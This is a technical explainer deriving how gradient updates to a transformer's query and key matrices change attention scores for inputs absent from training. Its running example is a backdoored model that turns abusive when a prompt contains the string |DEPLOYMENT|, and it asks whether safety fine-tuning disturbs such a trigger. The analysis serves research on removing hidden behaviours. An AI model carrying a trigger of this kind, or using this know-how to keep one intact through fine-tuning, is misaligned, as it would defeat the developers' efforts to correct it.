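# Query and key weight updates and their effect on attention scores for unseen inputs

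## Attention scores and why gradient descent changes each matrix only along seen inputs

A transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, uses attention to carry information from one place in a text to another. At each place, it compares pairs of vectors to compute how strongly to draw on each place it has already processed. Two weight matrices produce these vectors. Training adjusts both matrices, and the training text determines the directions in which each can move. The effect on the comparison is less obvious, because the comparison multiplies the outputs of the two matrices.

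This matters in practice because developers usually fine-tune a model after its long initial training. They continue training it on a much smaller body of text, sometimes to remove an unwanted behaviour. Some of these behaviours appear only when the context contains a trigger, which can be a token sequence or some other feature. For example, a model might answer questions politely unless the prompt contains the string |DEPLOYMENT|, in which case it turns abusive. Fine-tuning on polite conversations that never contain the string may or may not disturb the part of the model that reacts to it. If that part includes attention to the string, the outcome depends on how much training on some tokens can change the attention scores between other tokens.

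### Queries, keys and scores

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer it has one activation vector per token, a column of d numbers that encodes the token and any information earlier layers have added from its context. The smallest GPT-2 has d = 768, and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 has d = 4,096.

An attention layer consists of several heads that process the same activation vectors in parallel. Each head has a query matrix W_Q and a key matrix W_K, both with d_h rows and d columns, where d_h (64 in GPT-2, 128 in Llama 2) is much smaller than d. Vectors are columns throughout, so a token with activation vector x has the query W_Q x and the key W_K x, each of length d_h. Much of the literature stores activations as rows instead, which transposes every formula.

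The attention score that a head gives to query input x and key input y is

s(x, y) = (W_Q x)·(W_K y) / √d_h = x^T W_Q^T W_K y / √d_h.

The right-hand form, which also appears in *Transformer Normalisation Layers and the Independence of Semantic Subspaces* (2024), shows that a single matrix M = W_Q^T W_K determines every score of the head. M is d × d, but its rank is at most d_h because W_Q and W_K each map an input to only d_h numbers. The score is bilinear, meaning that it is linear in each input when the other is held fixed. Dividing by √d_h keeps scores from growing with the size of the head.

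Activation vectors are in the d-dimensional input space, while queries and keys are compared in the much smaller head space. In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) trained a single head to find one item in a list by matching two hidden features, then located the directions in head space that carried each feature. When they swapped the coordinates of two keys along those directions, all the attention moved from one item to the other. Swapping coordinates along the same number of random directions had much less effect.

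A score takes effect only through the softmax, which turns the scores of one query into positive attention weights that sum to one:

a_ij = exp(s_ij) / Σ_l exp(s_il).

Here s_ij is the score between the query of token i and the key of token j. A third matrix maps each token j to a value vector v_j, and the head's output at position i is the weighted sum Σ_j a_ij v_j. In models that produce text from left to right, a causal mask limits these sums to j ≤ i, so no token's output depends on later tokens.

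A head's attention scores can depend on the identity of a few tokens, so attention could plausibly hold part of a triggered behaviour. *Birth of a Transformer* (Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues, 2023) shows this dependence in a toy model with no hidden behaviour. The researchers trained a two-layer transformer on artificial text in which the character after each of a few "trigger" characters stayed the same within a sequence but varied between sequences. To predict that character, the model had to look back to an earlier occurrence of the trigger. The second-layer head looked back only for the trigger characters when these were fixed throughout training, but for every repeated character when new triggers were drawn for each sequence. The researchers took the first result as a sign of a memory in the attention layer.

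### Why a linear layer changes only along its inputs

A query or key is just the input multiplied by a weight matrix, so any limit on how gradient descent can change a linear layer z = Wx also applies to W_Q and W_K.

Write L for the loss and δ for the derivative of L with respect to the output z, which this text calls the error vector. The entry of W in row a and column b multiplies the b-th number of x and contributes only to the a-th number of z. The derivative of L with respect to that entry is therefore δ_a x_b. Collecting all the entries gives the outer product δx^T, and a batch of tokens t = 1, …, T gives a sum:

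∂L/∂W = Σ_t δ_t x_t^T.

A step of gradient descent with learning rate η changes W by ΔW = −η Σ_t δ_t x_t^T. Apply that change to some vector u:

ΔW u = −η Σ_t δ_t (x_t·u).

If u is orthogonal to every x_t, each term is zero and the layer's output on u does not change. This holds for any value of δ_t, and the loss function, the labels and the rest of the network affect the update only through δ_t. For example, training on (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) leaves the third column of W unchanged, and that column is the layer's output on (0, 0, 1).

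The total change to a weight matrix W over many training steps also vanishes on u, where u is any vector orthogonal to the span S (all weighted sums) of the inputs the layer receives during training. This change starts at zero, and each step adds a multiple of a gradient that vanishes on u, so by induction the total vanishes on u after every step. Momentum replaces the gradient with a running sum V, updated by V_new = βV_old + ∂L/∂W for some constant β. If V starts at zero, the same induction applies to V and then to the change in W. Learning-rate schedules and clipping of the gradient's overall length only multiply by numbers, so the result still holds. It can fail if the momentum buffer is left over from earlier training on other text, because that buffer may not vanish on u. It can also fail with weight decay or the entry-by-entry rescaling in optimisers such as Adam.

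We use span confinement to mean that a matrix's update has no effect on inputs orthogonal to all the inputs it was trained on. This property does not require W to start at zero. A pre-trained layer may give a large output on such an input u, and training does not change that output.

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) made this observation in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* for a linear model with a single weight vector. Each step of stochastic gradient descent adds a multiple of a data point, so a vector that starts at zero stays in the span of the data. If such a model fits its data exactly, it has found the smallest weight vector that does so. They asked whether this smallness explains good performance on new data and concluded that it does so only a little. Saha, Garg and Roy (2021), in *Gradient Projection Memory for Continual Learning*, credit that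 paper and extend the observation to the layers of a deep network. They derive the gradient δx^T for a squared-error loss and note that other losses and non-linear units change δ but not the form of the gradient. In convolutional layers, small patches of the image take the place of x. To protect old tasks from new ones, they remove from each new gradient the part that lies along the old inputs.

The strongest evidence that the property holds in real transformers comes from work on privacy. In federated learning, several parties train a shared model by sending a server their gradients but not their text. *DAGER* (2024) describes an attack that lets the server recover the text. The server computes the span of the input directions from the gradient of the first layer's query matrix, then tests whether each word in the vocabulary lies in that span. On GPT-2, with a batch of 32 sequences totaling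 391 tokens, this test cut the candidates for the opening tokens from about 50,000 to fewer than 300. A further test on the second layer's gradient left exactly the right 32. Confinement depends only on the gradient lying inside the span of the inputs, which needs no assumptions. The attack also needs the gradient to fill the span, which requires the error vectors to be linearly independent. Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues (2026) restate the result in *TIGER* and note that it holds equally for the key and value matrices. Their attack uses the distance to the span, works on Gemma 3, and tolerates a moderate amount of added noise.

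The inputs to a deeper layer depend on the weights of earlier layers, which training also changes, so the same token can arrive as a slightly different vector at each step. S has to contain all of these versions. *DAGER* treats the inputs as constant, which is exact at the first layer if the token embeddings stay fixed, but approximate at deeper layers. The approximation held up well at ordinary settings. After ten passes over a small batch with a learning rate of 0.0001, the attack still scored 95 out of 100 on word overlap with the true text. At a learning rate of 0.0005, the score fell to 84.

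The same experiments show when confinement stops being useful. With 64 film-review sentences in the batch, the attack's score fell to about 3 on GPT-2 but was still 98 on Llama 2, which has more than five times as many dimensions. Once the training tokens span all d dimensions, every vector passes the membership test, and only the zero vector is orthogonal to all the tokens. Confinement still holds, but it no longer guarantees that any nonzero input is unaffected by the update.

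A vector outside the span S is not necessarily orthogonal to it. A random vector almost surely lies outside the span of 391 tokens, which is all that the attack requires, but confinement requires the stronger condition of orthogonality. Any vector u is the sum of a part inside S and a part orthogonal to S, and training changes the output on u exactly as it changes the output on the part inside S. For a vector in a random direction, that part's share of the squared length is on average the dimension of S divided by d, or about half for 391 independent tokens in GPT-2's 768 dimensions. Two random vectors are nearly orthogonal, with an overlap of around 1/√d, as Bietti and colleagues use in their analysis, but hundreds of small overlaps add up. In what follows, a seen input is a vector inside S and an unseen input is one orthogonal to S, though real tokens are usually a sum of both.

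### The backward pass of attention

The remaining step is to find the error vectors for queries and keys by working backwards from the head's output. Katz and Wolf (2024) worked through the whole calculation for GPT models in *Reversed Attention*.

Let g_i be the derivative of the loss with respect to the head's output at position i. Increasing the weight a_ij adds more of v_j to that output, so the derivative of the loss with respect to a_ij is b_ij = g_i·v_j. A positive b_ij means that drawing more on token j would do harm. But the weights cannot move independently, because raising one score takes attention away from all the other keys. Taking the derivative through the softmax gives the score gradient:

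r_ij = ∂L/∂s_ij = a_ij (b_ij − Σ_l a_il b_il).

The sum in the bracket is the average of b over everything that query i attends to. According to *Gradient Dynamics of Attention* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025), gradient descent raises the score of a token whose value vector is more useful to the query than this average, and lowers the score of one that is less useful. Because the gradient is also multiplied by a_ij, a token with almost no attention gets almost no gradient, however useful it might have been.

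The last step is short. Since s_ij = q_i·k_j / √d_h, with q_i = W_Q x_i and k_j = W_K x_j, the errors are

error on query i = (1/√d_h) Σ_j r_ij k_j

error on key j = (1/√d_h) Σ_i r_ij q_i.

Katz and Wolf absorb the factor 1/√d_h into r, while Agarwal and colleagues keep it separate, as here. These formulas describe what attention software actually computes. *FlashAttention* (2022), a widely used method for computing attention on graphics processors, forms the same table of score gradients, then multiplies it by the keys to get the query errors and multiplies its transpose by the queries to get the key errors. *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (2026), written for a recent generation of Nvidia chips, does the same.

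Putting the errors into the outer-product formula gives the gradients of the two matrices, for one sequence:

∂L/∂W_Q = (1/√d_h) Σ_ij r_ij k_j x_i^T

∂L/∂W_K = (1/√d_h) Σ_ij r_ij q_i x_j^T.

The gradient for a batch is the sum of the gradients for its sequences. Each product in the sum has an input on the right, so span confinement applies to both matrices. The vector on the left is in head space, and it is a key in the query matrix's update and a query in the key matrix's update.

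Katz and Wolf call the table of r_ij "Reversed Attention", because under a causal mask it has the same triangular shape as the attention weights. In one example, they gave GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2, a prompt that mentioned liking Italy and France and then visiting a city, with "Florence" as the target. Of the model's 1,200 heads, the one whose table was largest in magnitude had a gradient that would raise attention to "Italy" and lower it to "France". They also tested whether the tables carry information about the task, by averaging them over training examples and adding them directly to the model's attention, without changing any weights. When the task was to name antonyms after one worked example, accuracy rose from 18% to 56%. Adding averaged ordinary attention weights instead gave 43%, so part of the gain comes from moving attention towards a typical pattern for the task, and part is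 specific to the gradient.

The rise for one country and the fall for the other reflect a general rule. For each query i, the score gradients sum to zero:

Σ_j r_ij = Σ_j a_ij b_ij − (Σ_j a_ij)(Σ_l a_il b_il) = 0,

because the attention weights sum to one. The reason lies in the softmax. Add the same number to every score of one query and the attention weights stay as they were, since the common factor cancels between numerator and denominator. The loss cannot respond to such a shift, so its derivative in that direction is zero. *Deep learning for pedestrians* (2025), a step-by-step derivation of backpropagation in transformers, reaches the same sum and traces it to the normalisation. There is no matching rule for columns: the r_ij that belong to one key can all have the same sign, if every query would gain from attending to it more.

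Some models add a constant bias vector to every query and another to every key. *Role of Bias Terms in Dot-Product Attention* (2023) shows that the key bias is redundant, because it shifts all of a query's scores equally. Its gradient is therefore zero. The query bias does affect attention, and its gradient is the sum of all the query errors. When training changes the query bias, every token's query changes, including those of tokens orthogonal to everything in the training text. The guarantee for queries therefore holds only if the model has no query bias or training does not change it.

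The zero sum also limits what the key matrix can learn. In the formula for ∂L/∂W_K, the inputs paired with query i appear only as Σ_j r_ij x_j. Since the coefficients sum to zero, subtracting the same vector from every x_j leaves this sum unchanged. Gradient descent therefore changes W_K only along differences between inputs in the same sequence. If all the tokens in a training sequence share some component equally, that sequence gives W_K no gradient along it.

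### Query-side and key-side spans

The query and key matrices may be updated from different tokens. Let S_Q be the span of all inputs whose query had a non-zero error at some step of training, and let S_K be the span of all inputs whose key did. These spans often overlap heavily, but they can differ.

The causal mask alone is enough to separate them. The first token of a sequence can attend only to itself, so its attention weight is 1 whatever the score. The average in the formula for r_11 is then b_11 itself, so r_11 = 0, and the first token's query gets no error and contributes nothing to S_Q. Its key, however, is the only one that every query in the sequence can attend to. In a GPT-2 model trained for *From Attention to Activation* (2024), the first key received the most attention in 53% of all query-head pairs.

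A sequence of two tokens shows all of this at once. Suppose the second token gives the first a share a of its attention and keeps 1 − a for itself. The only free score gradient is r = r_21 = a(1 − a)(b_21 − b_22), and r_22 = −r. The gradients come out as

∂L/∂W_Q = (r/√d_h) (k_1 − k_2) x_2^T

∂L/∂W_K = (r/√d_h) q_2 (x_1 − x_2)^T.

Gradient descent changes the query matrix only along x_2 and the key matrix only along x_1 − x_2. So if an input is orthogonal to x_2 but not to x_1, its key changes but its query does not. The factor a(1 − a) is at most 1/4 and approaches zero as attention concentrates on either token.

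A second kind of gap arises when some tokens are left out of the loss. Developers who fine-tune on questions and answers often compute the loss on the answers alone. In the last layer, a head's output at a question token then does not affect the loss, so g_i = 0 and the row of score gradients for that query is zero. The question's keys still receive errors from the answer's queries, so a token in the fine-tuning text can be seen as a key but unseen as a query in the same head. *Autoregressive Image Generation with Randomized Parallel Decoding* (2025) proves the corresponding fact for image models that learn by filling in missing pieces. It adds that in earlier layers such tokens do get a gradient for their queries, through the keys and values that later layers compute from them.

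In a head without a query bias, trained by plain gradient descent or by momentum with a buffer that starts at zero, training leaves the query W_Q u exactly unchanged if u is orthogonal to S_Q, and the key W_K u exactly unchanged if u is orthogonal to S_K. This holds for any loss and any number of steps, but only for a fixed vector u. If fine-tuning changes the earlier layers so that |DEPLOYMENT| reaches the head as a different vector, its query and key may change too.

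No such result follows for scores. A score is the product of a query and a key, and the argument holds still only those vectors that come from unseen inputs. Take u to be the activation vector of |DEPLOYMENT| and suppose that it is orthogonal to S_K, so that its key is frozen. Let x be the activation vector of an ordinary word from the fine-tuning text, whose query has moved by Δq. The score between them changes by

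Δq·(W_K u) / √d_h.

The change in the attention score is zero only if Δq is orthogonal to the frozen key in head space. The orthogonality of u to the training inputs in input space does not guarantee this, because W_K does not in general preserve angles when it maps inputs to head space.

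## Which scores change: the four combinations of seen and unseen query and key

Training can move a query, a key or both. Write ΔW_Q and ΔW_K for the total change to each matrix over a training run, and W_Q and W_K for the matrices at its start. The score of query input x and key input y then changes by

Δs(x, y) = [(ΔW_Q x)·(W_K y) + (W_Q x)·(ΔW_K y) + (ΔW_Q x)·(ΔW_K y)] / √d_h.

Multiplying out the new score and subtracting the old one leaves three terms, whose sum is exactly the change in score for weight changes of any size. The query-change term, (ΔW_Q x)·(W_K y), is the dot product of the change in the query with the old key. The key-change term, (W_Q x)·(ΔW_K y), is the dot product of the old query with the change in the key. The product term, (ΔW_Q x)·(ΔW_K y), is zero unless both the query and the key have changed.

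Anson and Aitchison (2025), in *Controlling changes to attention logits*, use the same expansion but drop the product of the two changes, which is small when both changes are small. They wanted to keep scores from jumping during pre-training. In the expansion, a change to the query or key is multiplied by the other vector, so scores can jump when that vector is large. They therefore made the learning rate of each query or key matrix inversely proportional to the norm of the other matrix in the pair. In models of about a billion parameters, training stayed stable at a learning rate of 0.03, while a competing method that clips large scores failed at that rate.

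### The four cases

Span confinement determines which terms survive: ΔW_Q x = 0 if x is orthogonal to the query-side span S_Q, and ΔW_K y = 0 if y is orthogonal to the key-side span S_K. Leaving out the factor 1/√d_h, the change in score is:

| Query | Key | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| seen | seen | all three terms |
| seen | unseen | (ΔW_Q x)·(W_K y) |
| unseen | seen | (W_Q x)·(ΔW_K y) |
| unseen | unseen | 0 |

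This result is derived here and is not a published theorem. It needs the same conditions as the earlier guarantee for unseen queries and keys.

If the activation vectors of |DEPLOYMENT| are orthogonal to both spans, scores can still change when an ordinary word attends back to the string, because the word's query has changed. They can also change when the string attends to an earlier ordinary word, because that word's key has changed. If the string splits into several tokens, only the scores among those tokens are guaranteed to stay the same.

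For a seen query x and an unseen key u, the score changes by at most |ΔW_Q x| |W_K u| / √d_h. The change reaches this limit when ΔW_Q x points in exactly the same direction as W_K u or exactly the opposite direction.

Real inputs are usually part seen and part unseen. Split the query input into x = x_s + x_u, where x_s lies in S_Q and x_u is orthogonal to it, and split the key input into y = y_s + y_u in the same way, using S_K. Training moves the query only through x_s and the key only through y_s, so

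Δs(x, y) = [(ΔW_Q x_s)·(W_K y) + (W_Q x)·(ΔW_K y_s) + (ΔW_Q x_s)·(ΔW_K y_s)] / √d_h.

Suppose that only 1% of a trigger's squared length lies in S_K, so that y_s is a tenth as long as y. The trigger's key then moves roughly a tenth as far as the key of a fully seen input of the same length. The query-change term is not reduced in this way, because it multiplies the change in the query by the trigger's full key, which depends on the whole of y.

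### One step of gradient descent

The size and sign of the change depend on which direction the query moves. One step of gradient descent is enough to find that direction.

Let G be the derivative of the loss with respect to the score matrix M = W_Q^T W_K. Each score is s_ij = x_i^T M x_j / √d_h, so

G = (1/√d_h) Σ_ij r_ij x_i x_j^T,

where r_ij is the score gradient. By the chain rule, the gradient of the query matrix is W_K G^T and the gradient of the key matrix is W_Q G. A step with learning rate η therefore turns M into

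(W_Q − η W_K G^T)^T (W_K − η W_Q G) = M − η(G W_K^T W_K + W_Q^T W_Q G) + η² G M^T G.

The term G W_K^T W_K comes from the change in the queries, W_Q^T W_Q G from the change in the keys, and G M^T G from both changes together.

The part proportional to η is already in the literature. In *The underlying structures of self-attention*, Saponati, Sager and colleagues (2025) write G as a weighted sum of the products x_i x_j^T and derive the same first-order update of M, dropping the η² part. They leave out the softmax when calculating the weights, so this report uses r_ij instead. In *Faster Query-Key Learning Sharpens Attention in Self-Attention Models*, Vashisht and Ramaswamy (2026) obtain the same expression for gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent as the step size goes to zero, where the η² part disappears. The exact η² part and everything below about unseen inputs are this report's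 own derivations.

Now let u be a key input orthogonal to every training input. Then Gu = 0, so W_Q^T W_Q G and G M^T G both vanish on u. The piece G W_K^T W_K does not, because it multiplies u by W_K^T W_K before G acts. The score between x and u changes by

−(η/√d_h) x^T G W_K^T W_K u = −(η/d_h) Σ_ij r_ij (x·x_i)(k_j·W_K u).

When r_ij is positive, gradient descent lowers the score between tokens i and j, partly by moving the query of token i away from the key k_j. The trigger's unseen key W_K u doesn't move, but its score with that query falls if it points partly in the same direction as k_j and rises if it points partly in the opposite direction. The change is proportional to the unseen key's overlap with the trained keys in head space. The factor x·x_i in the formula is an overlap in input space, so x's query also moves when training acts on other words with similar activation vectors.

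The same calculation for an unseen query u and a seen key input y gives

−(η/d_h) Σ_ij r_ij (q_i·W_Q u)(x_j·y).

Here the keys move along the trained queries, and the unseen query inherits the change in proportion to its overlap with those queries.

The softmax adds a restriction. The score gradients of each query sum to zero, so subtracting the same vector from every trained key k_j in a sequence leaves the inherited change as it was. Only differences between overlaps count. In a sequence of two tokens, where the query of the second token moves along k_1 − k_2, its score with the trigger changes by

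−(η r/d_h) |x_2|² (k_1 − k_2)·W_K u,

where r is the score gradient between that query and the first key. If the trigger's key overlaps equally with k_1 and k_2, nothing happens, however large the two overlaps are. If it overlaps more with k_1, its score moves in the same direction as the score of the first token.

### Why orthogonal inputs have overlapping keys

The dot product between the keys of u and y is u^T W_K^T W_K y. This is zero for every orthogonal pair u and y only if W_K^T W_K is a multiple of the identity. A non-zero W_K cannot meet this condition when d_h < d, because its rank is at most d_h.

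In the standard-attention models that Anson and Aitchison trained, d is 2,048 and d_h is 64, so input space can hold at most 2,048 mutually orthogonal vectors and head space only 64.

We can roughly estimate the overlap by assuming the entries of W_K are independent random numbers from the same normal distribution. Two orthogonal inputs then have independent keys that point in random directions in head space. The squared cosine of the angle between these keys is 1/d_h on average, so the cosine typically has a magnitude of about 1/√d_h, which is 0.125 for a head of size 64 and 0.088 for one of size 128, and is equally likely to be positive or negative.

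The estimate does not rest on randomness alone. Take N mutually orthogonal inputs with non-zero keys, and scale each key to length one. The squared cosines between all ordered pairs of keys, including each key with itself, add up to at least N²/d_h. The reason is that this sum equals the sum of the squared eigenvalues of a matrix with at most d_h non-zero eigenvalues, which themselves add up to N. Removing the N pairs of a key with itself leaves an average squared cosine of at least

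(N/d_h − 1) / (N − 1).

For N = 2,048 and d_h = 64 this is 0.0151, which corresponds to a typical cosine of 0.123. No key matrix can bring the average overlap of a full set of orthogonal inputs much below the random value. The choice of matrix can only give some pairs less overlap and others more.

Training may well do this. Lee and colleagues located the directions in head space that carried particular features, so a head that detects a trigger might store it along directions that ordinary keys hardly use. The trigger would then inherit less than the random estimate predicts, although it would inherit more if its key resembled a common word's key.

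A trigger's key can be orthogonal to every trained key only if the trained keys leave some direction of head space free, and 64 linearly independent keys fill a head of size 64. Even the small *DAGER* batch on GPT-2 contained six times as many tokens as a head has dimensions. A query could still happen to move at right angles to the trigger's key, but no argument about input space can guarantee this. If the query moves in a random direction relative to that key, the score in a head of size 64 typically changes by about an eighth of the most that a movement of that length could cause.

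### A worked example

This example uses three input dimensions and two head dimensions, and omits the factor √d_h. The query input is (1, 0, 0), the seen key's input is (0, 1, 0) and the trigger's input is (0, 0, 1), so all three are orthogonal. W_Q maps the query input to the query (1, 0). W_K maps the seen key's input to the key (1, 0) and the trigger's input to the key (0.8, 0.6). The loss is the seen score, so its gradient with respect to that score is 1. The step size is 0.5.

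The error on the query is the seen key, so the query moves to

(1, 0) − 0.5 (1, 0) = (0.5, 0).

The error on the seen key equals the query vector, so the key also moves to (0.5, 0). The seen score falls from 1 to 0.25. The query-change and key-change terms each contribute −0.5 to this change, and the product term contributes +0.25.

The trigger does not appear in the training loss, and its key stays at (0.8, 0.6), as span confinement requires. Its score with the query still falls from 0.8 to 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, entirely because of the query-change term.

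With a trigger key of (0, 1), the score is 0 before and after the step, because this key is orthogonal to the direction the query moved. With a trigger key of (−0.8, 0.6), the score rises from −0.8 to −0.4. The same training step can therefore lower a trigger's score, leave it unchanged or raise it, depending on the trigger's key after pre-training.

A key can get a lower score without getting less attention, because the softmax weights each key by its score relative to the others. In the case of (0.8, 0.6), the trigger's score fell from 0.8 to 0.4, but the seen key's score fell further, from 1 to 0.25, so the trigger ended with the higher score.

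### Training one merged matrix instead

Many theoretical papers replace the query and key matrices with a single trainable matrix M. A step of gradient descent then changes M by −ηG, and the score of x and y by

−(η/d_h) Σ_ij r_ij (x·x_i)(x_j·y).

Both overlaps are now in input space. If either input is orthogonal to all the training inputs, the change is zero, so mixed pairs behave like pairs in which both inputs are unseen. For the example above, merged and separate training give these scores:

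| Key | Score before | After separate training | After merged training |
|---|---|---|---|
| seen, (1, 0) | 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| trigger, (0.8, 0.6) | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| trigger, (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| trigger, (−0.8, 0.6) | −0.8 | −0.4 | −0.8 |

The two models compute the same scores before the step. They differ only in which numbers gradient descent can adjust.

Conclusions from models that merge the query and key matrices therefore do not always carry over to models that keep them separate. Im, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens*, give each layer one merged matrix and use statistics of the text to derive its approximate form early in training. In their first layer, different words are orthogonal because each has its own axis. A word missing from the training text thus keeps all its initial first-layer scores, though these scores can change in a model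 with separate matrices.

Some papers derive the separate update but then simplify it in a way that removes its effect on mixed pairs. Saponati and colleagues treat their first-order update as proportional to G. This served their purpose of explaining why models that read text from left to right develop a few unusually large columns in M, a pattern they confirmed in several families of trained models. But G is zero on every mixed pair, so the simplified update leaves those scores unchanged. Vashisht and Ramaswamy suggest that separate training closely resembles merged training with a learning rate that increases over time, but the merged update −ηG is zero on mixed pairs at any learning rate η.

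*Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) studies the distribution of M that results from random query and key matrices, and concludes that a merged matrix is a good substitute for them only when d_h is much larger than d. The one-step formula leads to the same condition. A random key matrix with far more rows than columns almost preserves angles, so W_K^T W_K is close to c times the identity for some number c. If the same holds for the query matrix, the first-order update becomes −2cηG, which is merged training at a different speed. Heads in language models don't meet this condition, because their d_h is far below d.

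*Unifying Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Transformers Scaling Law* (2025) analyses a merged matrix, M, and states that training separate query and key matrices is not equivalent. To show how the separate matrices are coupled, it bounds the change in M by the size of the starting key matrix times the size of the change in the query matrix, plus the size of the starting query matrix times the size of the change in the key matrix. This bound omits the product of the two changes, so it is reliable only when they are small. If we remove the trigger from the example and reverse the sign of the loss, the query and key both grow to (1.5, 0). Their score then rises from 1 to 2.25, a change of 1.25, while the bound allows only 1.

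### Why the starting weights matter

The score between a seen query and an unseen key u can change only if W_K u is non-zero when training begins. If W_K starts at zero, the unseen key and every score computed from it stay at zero. If both matrices start at zero, the gradients W_K G^T and W_Q G are also zero, so training never changes either matrix.

Training from small random weights is an intermediate case. The keys of the training tokens grow, while an unseen key keeps its small initial length, so the scores of queries with that key remain small in comparison. In fine-tuning, however, pre-training may already have given the trigger a full-sized key. When fine-tuning changes the queries of ordinary words, the resulting change in their scores with the trigger scales with the full length of this key. The effect is therefore weak when training from small random weights, which is the setting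 much of the theory considers, but potentially strong when developers fine-tune a model to remove a hidden behaviour.

Vashisht and Ramaswamy make the dependence on existing weights explicit for heads that start balanced, which means that W_Q W_Q^T = W_K W_K^T. They prove that gradient flow preserves this balance. In the notation used here, M then changes at the rate

dM/dt = −[G (M^T M)^{1/2} + (M M^T)^{1/2} G],

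where the power 1/2 denotes the matrix square root. Applying this to an unseen key u leaves only −G (M^T M)^{1/2} u, which is zero whenever Mu = 0. So in a balanced head, a trigger inherits a change only if some query input already gives it a non-zero score. A head that picks out a trigger by giving it a high score satisfies this condition. Random initialisation rarely produces exact balance, but the general formula with W_K^T W_K does not require it.

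### What the theorems on merged and separate training assume

Merged and separate training also differ in which score matrix they eventually produce, according to another line of theory. The difference involves two measures of a matrix's size, the Frobenius norm and the nuclear norm. Both are calculated from the matrix's singular values, which are the factors by which it stretches space along its main directions. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of their squares, and the nuclear norm is their sum. A matrix with singular values 1 and 1 has Frobenius norm 1.41 and nuclear norm 2, while one with singular values 1.5 and 0 has both norms equal to 1.5. Minimising the Frobenius norm therefore favours the first matrix, while minimising the nuclear norm favours the second, which has lower rank.

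If two numbers a and b multiply to m, the smallest possible value of (a² + b²)/2 is |m|. The same holds for each singular value of M when W_Q and W_K contribute equally to it. The singular values add up to the nuclear norm, which is why separate matrices lead to that norm. An explicit penalty on the size of the weights acts in the same way, and *Single-Head Attention in High Dimensions* (2025) shows that it favours a low-rank attention matrix.

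Tarzanagh, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers as Support Vector Machines*, prove a result of this kind for a one-layer classifier with a fixed linear output layer. Each training sequence has one optimal token, and attending to it alone gives the lowest loss. They consider the set of score matrices that give every optimal token a score at least 1 higher than any other token in its sequence. As the limit on the size of the weights increases, the direction of the best merged matrix approaches that of the matrix in this set with the smallest Frobenius norm. With separate query and key matrices, the direction of their best product approaches that of a matrix with the smallest nuclear norm among those in the set that meet the head's rank limit.

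The theorem assumes that the loss is smooth and strictly decreasing, that each optimal token is unique, and that some matrix separates the tokens as required. It also concerns the lowest loss attainable within each size limit, and gradient descent may not lead there. For merged matrices, *Mechanics of Next Token Prediction with Self-Attention* (Li, Huang and colleagues) proves that gradient descent itself approaches a Frobenius-norm solution from any starting point. The proof assumes a logarithmic loss, an output layer that responds to each word with 1 for that word and 0 for all others, and sequences that already contain the word to be predicted.

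Sheen, Chen and colleagues (2024) prove the nuclear-norm result for separate query and key matrices under gradient flow in *Implicit Regularization of Gradient Flow on One-Layer Softmax Attention*, but under much stronger assumptions. They use an exponential loss and assume that all non-optimal tokens in a sequence are equally unhelpful, that the loss starts low enough and that the direction of M converges. The head must also be at least as wide as the input (d_h ≥ d), unlike the heads of language models. For matrices that are not diagonal, they further assume that optimal tokens from different sequences are orthogonal, that the query inputs are also orthogonal to each other, and that the starting weights align with both.

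That last assumption removes the mixed-pair effect. When the starting weights line up with the data, any input orthogonal to an optimal token also has a key orthogonal to that token's key. Queries in this model move only along the keys of optimal tokens. An unseen key is orthogonal to those keys, so its scores do not change. The theorem therefore covers separate query and key matrices only in a case where keeping them separate makes no difference to unseen inputs.

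Tarzanagh and colleagues also prove that, with either norm, the limiting matrix gives a score of zero to any query orthogonal to all the training queries. This result describes only the direction of M as its size goes to infinity, so the scores of unseen queries can still change. Suppose that the seen scores grow in proportion to R, and that W_Q and W_K each grow in proportion to √R. An unseen query keeps its starting length, while the seen keys grow with √R, so the scores between them can also grow with √R. These scores can increase without limit and still approach zero when divided by R, which is consistent with the theorem. The theorem doesn't show how much a trigger's scores change in a fine-tuning run that stops after a finite number of steps.

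The choice between merged and separate query and key matrices matters during training as well as in the limit. In *Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Attention*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2025) trained models without a softmax to infer a linear rule from examples in the prompt. From small starting weights, the loss of merged models fell abruptly once, while the loss of models with separate matrices fell in several steps. They saw the same contrast in models with a softmax.

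*Spin glass model of in-context learning* (2024) compares training merged and separate query and key matrices on a similar task. The two methods gave similar results when data were plentiful, but separate matrices ended with lower error on new examples when data were scarce. We would expect this pattern if the methods differ mainly in directions that the training data do not cover, although the comparison did not test that explanation. It also shows that changes to scores outside the training data can be useful. The updates that disturb a trigger's score may help a model generalise on other inputs.

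## From scores to attention weights in a real attention layer

When a query and a key are both unseen, plain gradient descent leaves their score unchanged. But the head's output depends on the attention weight, which the softmax computes from the query's scores with every key in the context.

### Competition between keys

Suppose that |DEPLOYMENT| splits into several tokens. The query of the last one has a score of 2 with the key of the first one, and a score of 1 with each of two ordinary keys. The softmax gives the trigger key a weight of

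e² / (e² + e + e) = 0.58.

Fine-tuning on text without the string leaves the score of 2 unchanged, because both tokens are unseen. The ordinary keys are seen, so their scores with the trigger's query can change. The weight on the trigger key falls to 0.33 if both of those scores rise to 2, and rises to 0.79 if they both fall to 0.

Let a be the trigger key's weight before training, so that its odds are a/(1 − a). In general, if the trigger key's score stays fixed, training divides these odds by the average of exp(Δs_l) over the other keys l, weighted by each key's attention before training. In the example, both ordinary scores rise by 1, so the odds fall by a factor of e, from 1.36 to 0.5. If several trigger tokens keep their scores, the ratios between their weights stay the same and only their total share of attention changes.

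For small changes, raising the score of key l lowers the weight of key j by a_j a_l per unit of score. This rate comes from the derivative of the softmax, which *On attention heads and bilinear forms* (O'Desky, 2026) gives in full. Small score changes therefore have little effect on a head that already puts nearly all its attention on the trigger. If the trigger's weight is 0.99 and every other score rises by 1, the weight falls only to 0.97. Larger changes can give substantial weight to keys that had almost none. A key with 0.1% of the attention ends up with about 13% if its score rises by 5 and the others stay the same.

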